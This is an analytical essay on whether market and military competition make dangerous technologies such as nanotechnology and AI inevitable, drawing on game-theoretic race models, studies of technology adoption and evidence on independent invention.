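# Do Market Forces Make Dangerous Technologies Inevitable? The Argument and Its Effect on Nanotechnology and AI Policy

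## What it means to say a technology is inevitable

The inevitability claim is the view that someone will build any technology that is feasible and profitable, whatever any one company or government decides. Engineers, investors and politicians have made this claim about technologies including the World Wide Web, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). The claim matters most when a technology is dangerous, because a person who accepts it will tend to think that refusing to build the technology is pointless, since someone else will build and control it anyway.

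A clear early version of the argument appears in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Eric Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. It is mainly about molecular manufacturing, Drexler's proposal to build products with programmable machines that place molecules precisely. The book calls it a truism that in a diverse, competitive world a fairly cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses "will almost surely be developed and used". It says it is hard to imagine how nanotechnology could fail to appear unless civilisation collapsed. The same chapter raises concerns about programmable "germs" for warfare and calls the prospect of a nanotechnology arms race terrifying. The book treats inevitability as a reason to start work on such problems early.

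### The argument step by step

As numbered premises, their reasoning runs like this:

1. The technology is feasible.
2. Building it pays.
3. Many actors could build it.
4. Nobody can stop all of them.
5. Therefore someone will build it.

Feasibility is a question of physics and engineering, and the evidence for it is calculations, prototypes and the falling cost of parts. Debates about inevitability often skip this question, because people seldom argue over how to stop something they think is impossible. But the argument for inevitability can fail on feasibility. Prominent chemists denied that Drexler's machines could work, and thirty-five years after his book, nobody has built a molecular factory of the kind he imagined.

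Evidence that a technology is worth building is commercial or strategic. It includes what buyers spend on the nearest substitute, what firms and defence ministries already put into research, and how soon the return comes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their AI company Mechanize, rest most of their case on the premise that building is worthwhile. They argue that societies can constrain nuclear power because coal, gas and hydropower do the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. In their view, a technology that has no substitute and gives a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage will be built despite any attempt to prevent it. These conditions make the claim easier to defend but limit it to fewer technologies. Anyone who calls a particular technology inevitable on these grounds has to show first that it has no adequate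 substitute.

In 1991 Drexler and his co-authors counted at least eight nations that could launch satellites independently and at least seven that had detonated nuclear devices, with two more probably close. They noted that countries had very seldom given one another these abilities. Several states can therefore develop such technologies separately, but few had done so, and a ban on seven or eight governments is a different undertaking from a ban on every laboratory in the world.

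The premise that nobody can stop every developer of a technology depends on the historical record of bans, treaties and export controls. *Unbounding the Future* (1991) argues that partial success would be worse than useless. A moderately successful campaign against nanotechnology would push research out of public universities into corporate and military laboratories, a more successful one would push it into classified programmes, and an astonishingly successful one would leave it to repressive governments. Only a total ban would work, and it would have to cover the United States, the Soviet Union, Iran, Brazil, the part of Colombia that the Medellín cartel controlled, and eventually suburban garages in Pittsburgh. This argument assumes that the aim is to prevent the technology permanently. Partial success has some value if the aim is delay, and the book itself supports regulation chiefly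 to allow time to develop defences.

Even if many actors could build a technology and would gain by it, it does not follow that one of them will. People usually reason that with enough actors, somebody is sure to go ahead, and simple arithmetic gives this some support. If each of seven actors has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and each decides independently, all seven hold back about 48 per cent of the time. With twenty actors, the figure drops to 12 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, and often one actor's choice may depend on the others' or on something that affects them all. A treaty or a shared fear can make many actors hold back together, and a visible rival can make them all go ahead.

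### Five meanings of "inevitable"

The conclusion that someone will build a technology is weaker than it sounds. "Inevitable" can mean that the capability will exist somewhere, one day. It can also mean that the technology will arrive by a given date, arrive before or after certain other technologies, take a given form, or come into wide use.

Someone could believe that once engineers had batteries and motors, one of them was certain to build an electric car, yet deny that it was inevitable when the car would arrive, which technologies would come before it, what form it would take, or how widely people would use it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has suggested a moderate position on which practical electric cars could have come five or ten years sooner if people had made costly investments early. Good batteries might have come before the mass-market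 petrol car. The standard vehicle might have been a hired cab whose battery an attendant swaps at a depot, instead of a private car that the owner charges at home. Electric cars were on the road in the early twentieth century, but hardly anybody drove one for most of the following hundred years.

Some people do defend the stronger meanings. In that February 2025 interview with Wiblin, Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that breakthroughs often have a window of time in which they are likely to happen. The key ideas for training neural networks, the software behind current AI, came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so the discovery is unlikely to come much later either. This argument is about the date of a breakthrough, but it sets that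 date only loosely, since a window may be years wide and a few years can matter a good deal to people who need time to prepare.

People who call a technology inevitable often mean different things. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit claimed that nanotechnology would exist and expected it to be widely used, but they thought its form was still open. They proposed that the public should get only approved products, made by machines that could not copy themselves. Barnett and colleagues go much further. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses, though they allow that bans can cause delay. They therefore treat a technology's existence, order and form as inevitable, but largely not its date. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago rejects this total determinism and defends differential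 technology development, the policy of advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. He is disputing the order in which technologies arrive, and he could be right about that while accepting that full automation will exist one day.

People also slide from "nobody can stop it" to "nobody should stop it", and then to "everyone should hurry it along". The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, draws a comparison with death, which nobody can prevent but doctors still postpone. Hardly anyone thinks the certainty of death is a reason to hasten it.

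### Technological determinism and its critics

The inevitability claim belongs to an older and broader family of views called technological determinism, which has two parts. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, with each invention leading to the next largely regardless of what people want. The second is that technology shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) described the naive form of determinism as a belief in both.

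A person can accept one half of determinism without the other, as Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester shows. Researchers at the University of California worked on the machine from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester reshaped a society, but it gives little support to the half of determinism that the inevitability claim needs, which is that technology develops by its own logic. The machine came out of decades of university research that, as Winner tells it, tended to favour big agricultural businesses, and the researchers bred a tougher, less tasty tomato to survive the handling.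 A determinist could answer that savings this large would have led someone to build the machine sooner or later. That may well be right, but then the cause is profit, and a change in what is profitable could change the outcome.

Dafoe published a typology of determinist views in 2015 and later discussed its main strands with 80,000 Hours. He treats a theory as more determinist the more weight it gives to technology's autonomy and its power over society. One strand, technological politics, concerns people who pursue political ends through design, as the planners of Paris did when they cut broad, straight boulevards to hinder street fighting. A second, technological momentum, is the inertia of large systems. For example, Americans who have built spread-out cities around the car find it hard to create a dense centre for pedestrians. A third stresses unintended consequences, which push societies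 in directions that nobody chose. A fourth concerns long-run patterns that seem to persist whoever is in charge, such as growth in the energy a civilisation can harness or the regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Dafoe explains these patterns by military and economic competition.

Of these, only the long-run patterns give much support to the inevitability claim. Momentum makes a technology hard to remove after it has arrived but does not make its arrival certain, and unintended consequences should make forecasters less confident in any prediction.

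Momentum is one source of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make some later technologies cheaper or likelier than others. Where path dependence is strong, the order in which technologies appear and the forms they take may depend on who invested first. In his 1998 MIT Technology Review column *Prophets of Inevitability*, Winner argues that household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose decades ago. Dafoe suspects that many such stories exaggerate path dependence, and that the winning technology was usually more viable from the start. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody invested equally in gas refrigerators, so we can't observe whether they would have been as good.

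The main rivals of the determinists hold that social choices shape technology. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out this approach in 1984, using the history of the bicycle. In the nineteenth century, young sportsmen admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other riders thought it dangerous. Makers tried many designs before the low "safety" bicycle with air-filled tyres won out. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the design everyone now recognises came out of a contest between groups with different needs over what counted as a working bicycle. This is strong evidence that social choices shape the form a technology takes, but much weaker evidence that they decide whether it exists at all, since every group wanted some sort of bicycle.

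Winner belongs to neither camp. He thought the social view was a useful corrective, but complained that, taken literally, it leaves no room for the hardware to matter. He also separated the choice of whether to adopt a technology, such as a dam or a supersonic airliner, from choices about its features after the decision to go ahead. The later addition of electronic sorters to the tomato harvester was a choice of features, and it changed who gained from the machine. Someone who has lost the argument over adoption, or thinks it was never winnable, can still try to influence the features.

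Dafoe tries to reconcile the two views by pointing to the scale at which scholars work. Those who study a single invention closely see people making decisions and tend to conclude that choice determines how technology develops, while those who study centuries see trends and tend to credit structure. He thinks each view can be right at its own scale. This seems sensible, but it leaves open which view is right at the scale that matters most for policy, that of a handful of firms and governments over years and decades.

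Academic opinion and public talk about inevitability now differ widely. Winner wrote in 1998 that historians and sociologists of technology found ideas of inevitability laughable. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), finds that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, from Senator Bernie Sanders to computer scientists, still presents it as a force at some level beyond control. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that the prominent debates over AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed and will change. If so, technical facts about AI alone will not settle those debates.

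### The market version and the military version

In the market version of the claim, a firm builds the technology because customers will pay for it, and if it declines, a competitor will take those customers. In the military version, a state builds the technology because it fears that a rival state will, even if there are no customers. The atomic bomb is the standard example of the military version. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb before Germany did. Fear of a German bomb was enough to drive the programme, although Germany, as Zachary points out in Technology and Society, never mounted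 a sustained effort of its own.

Defenders of the inevitability claim often conflate the two versions, as the 1991 statement does when it cites commercial and military uses together. The distinction matters because different things would defeat each version. A government can make a product unprofitable through taxes, liability or a ban on sales, and a firm shut out of the large markets loses much of its reason to build it. None of these measures works well on a military programme, because the state that would have to enforce them is also the customer. Military restraint depends on what each state believes about the others. For this reason, Drexler and his co-authors feared that a public campaign against nanotechnology would guarantee money for secret military research, even in the most honest countries.

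In the market version, a technology "pays" if it is profitable for its developer. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, as when a fast driver endangers pedestrians. The captured return is the part of a technology's total benefit that its developer can turn into income. A technology can therefore pay and still do more harm than good, if most of the harm falls on outsiders. A beneficial technology can also fail to pay. Dafoe observes that somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car, since it doesn't require a combustion engine, yet drivers waited decades for it. One plausible reason is a low captured return, because much of the benefit of a safety device goes to people who never pay its inventor. If a law makes developers pay for the harm they cause to others, a technology that paid before may stop paying, in which case the second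 premise is false and the market argument fails.

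## How profit and rivalry push dangerous technologies forward

### One firm

A firm that is deciding whether to build a technology compares the income it expects with the costs it expects to pay. Let S be the technology's total benefit to everyone, a the share of that benefit the firm captures, C the cost of building it, H the expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability) and h the share of that harm the firm bears. The firm builds if

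aS > C + hH

and society gains only if

S > C + H

One of these conditions can hold while the other fails. Suppose that S is 100, C is 5 and H is 200, and that the firm captures a tenth of the benefit and bears a hundredth of the harm. The firm earns 10, spends 5 on building and expects to pay 2 for harm, leaving it 3 ahead. Society gains 100 but bears the 5 spent on building and 200 in harm, so it ends up 105 worse off. The firm's managers could know all five numbers exactly and still go ahead.

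But the firm's profit disappears if it bears 2.5 per cent of the harm or captures only 7 per cent of the benefit, and governments can change both shares. Liability law can raise the firm's share of the harm, h, only so far, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. If the harm would be many times what the firm is worth, h stays small however strict the law is.

The same inequality also applies to useful inventions that go unbuilt, such as the early seatbelt. If the technology were harmless but the firm could capture only 2 per cent of the benefit, the firm would lose 3 by building it, so it would not build it and society would miss a gain of 95.

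In practice, innovators seem to keep only a tiny fraction of what society gains from technological advance, as the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2005) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work, gives his estimate that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus in American business outside farming since the Second World War. The surplus is roughly the value of an innovation to society beyond the cost of producing it. Nordhaus estimated that an innovator captures about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this share then shrinks.

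If 2.2 per cent is typical, a technology's total benefit must exceed about 45 times its developer's costs for building it to be profitable. The firm in the example would earn 2.2 against costs of 7, so it would not build the technology unless the total benefit rose from 100 to about 318. (These figures are approximate because Nordhaus measured a share of the surplus after costs, while the inequality uses a share of the whole benefit.) The market incentive to build a technology is therefore much weaker than its total benefit suggests, and someone who argues that a technology is inevitable because it would be enormously useful still has to show that its developer could capture enough of the benefit to cover the costs.

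But the estimate is an average over a whole economy and several decades, while inevitability claims tend to be about exceptional technologies. A firm with a strong patent or a dominant position may capture far more than 2.2 per cent. Even 2.2 per cent of a trillion-dollar benefit is $22 billion, which would pay for a great deal of research.

Firms and investors also act on the share they expect to capture, which may be very different from the share they get. Nordhaus imagined that after 1995 productivity growth in the "new economy" of computing and communications had jumped from 5 to 15 per cent a year at no cost, adding about $75 billion a year to social surplus at first. If the new firms could keep 90 per cent of the surplus, their market value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to its actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Investors were pricing these firms as though the firms might keep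 nearly all the surplus, when innovators had historically kept about a fiftieth. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) reports that Nordhaus gave excessive optimism as one reason innovators work for so little. A low captured return therefore slows development less than it would if everyone estimated it correctly.

### Many developers

When several developers could build the same technology, the least reluctant of them decides whether it appears. If each of N developers goes ahead with probability q, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

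1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 5 per cent, twenty developers give a 64 per cent chance that somebody builds the technology, and a hundred developers give more than 99 per cent. If q is only 0.5 per cent, the chance with twenty developers is under 10 per cent. The risk therefore depends on how tempted each developer is, as well as on how many could build the technology.

The inevitability claim is stronger over longer periods. Suppose that each developer's chance of going ahead in a single year, q, is 0.5 per cent, and that the same twenty developers face the decision every year. The chance that at least one has built the technology passes 60 per cent after ten years and reaches 99 per cent after fifty. Constant reluctance therefore only delays the technology, and preventing it altogether would require q to keep falling. This supports the claim that a capability will exist one day, but not that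 it will exist soon.

This can go wrong even when developers are not selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises in a group of agents who care only about the common good, when each can take a step that would affect all the others. If each agent acts on its own judgement of whether the step is a good idea, someone will take it more often than is best for the group.

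The unilateralist's curse comes from honest errors. Suppose that a technology would do one unit of net harm, and that well-meaning laboratories estimate its value separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single laboratory would mistake the technology for a beneficial one about 16 per cent of the time. With five laboratories, at least one would make the mistake 58 per cent of the time, and with twenty, 97 per cent of the time. The laboratory that goes ahead is the one with the highest estimate, which is also likely to be the most mistaken. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same effect in auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because every other potential buyer thought the item was worth less.

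As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent gives weight to what the others think before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay on an internet forum, emphasizes their admission that history does not clearly support the principle. Plenty of progress has come from people who ignored the opinion of their time, and a rule that restrained reckless people would have restrained them too. This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule. It has less force for technologies that could do irreversible harm, because other people could not correct a maverick's mistake as they usually can.

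Shared rules and shared suppliers link developers' decisions, which the formula and the laboratory example treat as independent. Suppose twenty developers still have a 5 per cent chance each on average, but half the time a shared rule holds and nobody builds. The other half of the time the rule fails, and each developer independently goes ahead with probability 10 per cent. The chance that somebody builds drops from 64 to 44 per cent, and it can never pass 50 per cent however many developers join.

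A shared supplier has the same effect, because it can stop all its customers at once by refusing to sell. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them look for such a chokepoint. Uranium and plutonium are chokepoints for nuclear weapons, and these studies propose that advanced computer chips could be one for AI.

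### Two rivals

A visible rival can push developers to build a dangerous technology because the value of building it often depends on what the rival does. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to build one. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if neither builds, and each does worst if it holds back alone. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 4p to A, and building is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better whenever p is more than one half. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

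If the payoff for building alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, building is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. That is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever p is. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would gain by building.

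Which game two rivals are in depends on the technology. Building alone is worth a great deal if a short lead gives lasting dominance. It is worth less if the state that held back can catch up or defend itself, or if the technology endangers the builder's own population. Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies that give an overwhelming advantage, which in effect restricts it to the prisoner's dilemma.

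Speed of detection also matters. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and that each stops cooperating for good once it catches the other building the technology. A state that cheats gets 5 for one year and then 1 a year, instead of 4 every year. If the chance that the game continues into the next year is always more than one in four, cheating leaves a state worse off. Repeated play does not deter cheating if a single year's lead is enough to win outright, because there is no later round in which to punish the cheat.

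In the assurance game, the expectation of a race can be enough to start one. Suppose A puts the chance of B's restraint at 60 per cent. Holding back is worth 2.4 and building is worth 2.2, so A holds back. Then speeches and newspaper articles persuade A's leaders that B is bound to build, and their estimate falls to 40 per cent. Building is now worth 1.8 and holding back 1.6, so A builds, and B sees this and does the same. Each government now has evidence that it was right about the other, although the technology has not changed and both would have preferred mutual restraint. The claim that a race is inevitable does most damage in cases like this, where it is false because both states could have held back. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would have made no difference, because both states would have built anyway.

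### Safety in a race

Real developers can also choose how carefully to build, and a race may affect their care more than their decision to go ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* for a race to build the first very powerful AI, though they say the model also applies to other races where being first is a large advantage.

In their model, n teams compete. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds,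 and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then pick the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se, the difference between winning and letting an equally careful rival win. But the team is also less safe when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

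If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its lead over the second team, Δ, determines how careful it can be. The second team could win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. This isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. So with full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times in five. In a third version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams take the most risk.

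The table shows the probability of disaster that follows from their formulas when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes every case safer, and so does a higher μ, because skill then counts for more and teams gain less by cutting corners. When skill counts for almost nothing, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Extra teams usually add danger. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal, enmity is moderate and teams know only their own capability. A larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, risk-taking team will win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

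Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, because teams that know where they stand can work out how much safety they need to give up. Knowing every team's capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other conditions. With low enmity and low μ, as in the table, full knowledge is safer, but with two teams at full enmity and μ at 2, the risk is 42 per cent under full knowledge and 33 per cent if each team knows only its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see some value in secrecy, but they note that it also makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement would need. They prefer measures that reduce enmity or the number of teams, such as joint projects and mergers.

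A later model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the first-mover rewards of a patent race. In this model too, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Investing in safety can also raise the total risk in the model, because a developer with better safeguards may feel able to deploy a less mature system sooner.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a race in which no team can decline to build and calculates how dangerous it would be, so it is not evidence that developers have to race. It does show that "someone will build it" leaves out the level of risk. In the model, the same technology can arrive with a disaster risk of 80 per cent or of zero, depending on how many teams are racing and how much they dislike one another.

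### Competition between societies

Dafoe explains long-run trends in technology by military and economic competition, as part of a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Responding to the old saying that technology merely opens a door, he told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that in the short run, a community can adopt or refuse whatever technology it likes. But every way of life needs resources, and a community eventually competes with neighbours for them. If a neighbour has adopted a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the community must either copy it or become weaker relative to its neighbour.

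Competition can drive policy even when nobody is fighting, because governments imagine how a war or a trade contest would go and change course in advance. Aircraft designers similarly test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its faults before it causes a crash. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this process. It makes the theory hard to test, as he partly concedes, because a critic can say that a belief in national greatness or in capitalism drove the same decisions.

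Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, and Japan went without modern weapons for roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years, a revolution had installed a government determined to learn everything it could from Western industry. The example supports the theory, since foreign power clearly ended Japan's refusal. But the refusal lasted as long as it did partly because the sea made Japan hard to invade. Competition could not force Japan to change until it reached Japan, so the theory predicts that a society with secure borders or friendly neighbours has more freedom to refuse. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined greatly in the modern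 era, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Solstad offer a test on a much larger scale. They point out that most countries import nearly all their technology, and that new technology threatens existing businesses, which lobby governments to keep it out. They cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. In their theory, a government overrules the lobbyists when it fears other states, so countries should adopt technology faster when the world is more competitive.

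They measured competition by how evenly states shared six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. When a few states hold most of these resources, the system is concentrated and, on their theory, less competitive. They then tracked the yearly growth in units per person of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Their main analysis has 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year. It controls for civil war, war between states, type of government and the use of the same technology in nearby countries.

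At the average level of concentration, use of a technology grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, use grew by 5.6 per cent a year, about 31 per cent faster. This effect was larger than that of war, civil war or a change in the type of government. Excluding televisions and cash machines from the analysis, since they are of little use against a foreign threat, made the relationship about 20 per cent stronger, as the theory predicts.

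The number of observations overstates the evidence, because every country has the same value for world concentration in a given year. Milner and Solstad also ran the analysis on 188 yearly world averages and found the same pattern, with concentration accounting for roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the variation, depending on how they measured it. They also found that past changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption, even after accounting for past adoption, but that changes in adoption do not help to predict later changes in concentration. This test shows which change came first, but a third factor could still have caused both.

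Sweden's railways suggest how the mechanism may work. Parliament had debated and rejected state funding for them for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Parliament met the next month and soon decided on large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, a leading supporter, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. Speakers had long known that railways could carry troops, so the war seems to have added more to the project's urgency than to what people knew about it.

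These results support the adoption part of Dafoe's theory, but they don't show that competition makes invention certain. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for the twenty technologies they studied. Adoption also continued when competition was weak, and by the same arithmetic it would have grown by nearly 3 per cent a year with concentration one standard deviation above average. Competition changed how fast existing technologies spread, and most of the twenty were machines that their users had little reason to fear.

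For dangerous technologies, another observation in the same paper may be more useful. When only a few states hold power, they can more easily act together against the spread of a technology. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear technology from other countries, even while they competed fiercely with each other.

### Mistaken races

Governments respond to perceived rivalry, and they have sometimes perceived a race that did not exist. In 1942, as the Manhattan Project got under way, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up. Hardly any of his colleagues did the same, and the first test took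 place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s, many American officials and journalists believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from early spy satellites to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but even after learning this it deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years.

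A government can be wrong about whether it is in a race and still act reasonably. In the assurance game above, a state loses 1 if it builds needlessly and 1 if it wrongly holds back, so restraint makes sense only when the chance that the rival is holding back exceeds one half. Being the only side without an atomic bomb in a war against Hitler would have been far worse than a loss of 1. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −9, the chance must exceed 91 per cent. Nobody in Washington in 1942 could have been that sure that Germany was holding back.

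Some rivals did race in secret. The Soviet Union had its own bomb project and spies inside the Manhattan Project, and it tested a weapon in 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. The physicist Georgy Flyorov was one of the people who urged Stalin to start the project. In 1942 he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, concludes from the spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

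These cases qualify the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest. The teams in their model already know they are in a race, and they use what they learn about one another's strength to decide how much to skimp on safety. The American governments of 1942 and 1960 did not know whether the other side was racing at all. In an assurance game, restraint becomes the better choice when a side has reliable evidence that its rival has held back. Satellites could supply that evidence in 1961 because missile launchers are large and stand in the open. Much less of a laboratory's work on a bomb design can be photographed.

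## Whether the same technologies would be invented anyway

Georgy Flyorov could guess that a secret bomb project existed because physicists in several countries had reached the same point in their research and could see the same next step. If most technologies are like this, one inventor giving up makes very little difference, because someone else will soon have the same idea. Researchers have tried to measure how often that happens.

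### Inventions with more than one inventor

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each took a telephone design to the US patent office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases. He thought such "multiples" were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* says that when an invention has a single inventor, the reason is often an accident or a mistake in an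 experiment.

A list of inventions that several people made independently cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. Matt Clancy reviewed studies that count both kinds in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, someone else gets the result first in about 2.5 per cent of projects. A later study of biologists who work out the shapes of proteins found a rate of 2.9 per cent. The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever had invented first, so the patent office had to rule when two applicants claimed the same invention. It made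 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02 per cent.

These figures probably understate how many people could have stepped in. A scientist who learns that a rival has finished usually drops the project, and an inventor who finds an existing patent has little reason to file another. Either might have succeeded if the first person had stopped, but neither appears in the data. Michaël Bikard, who studies pairs of papers that report the same discovery, points out in INSEAD Knowledge that science lets several teams share the credit, while the system for technological inventions does not.

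The rates are much higher for famous inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. He looked for other people who had independently described a plausible mechanism, made a serious attempt, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one such effort for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). The rate hardly varied between decades or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

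Potter's wider count is generous enough to include Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which he almost certainly could not have made work with the materials of his day. Independence is also hard to establish. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The narrower figure of 38 per cent is therefore safer, and it is still more than ten times the rate for scientific papers.

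The gap probably exists because important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that people would rediscover the central ideas if they were lost, but that many minor ones would stay lost. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes some discoveries of this kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of independent multiple discoveries.

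War and politics have occasionally separated groups of scientists for long enough to test whether they would make the same discoveries independently. During the First World War, researchers on opposing sides largely stopped citing each other, and the subjects of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed areas that Americans had barely studied. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned how much work Soviet scientists had done on similar ones. Yet when Soviet and American mathematicians came back into contact, the quality of mathematics does not seem to have changed dramatically, which suggests that each side already had most of the other's central results.

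### Inventions that nobody made

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that made it through some filter. These lists include only inventions that somebody made and that later became well known. Nobody can list the useful devices that people could have built in 1850 but still haven't thought of.

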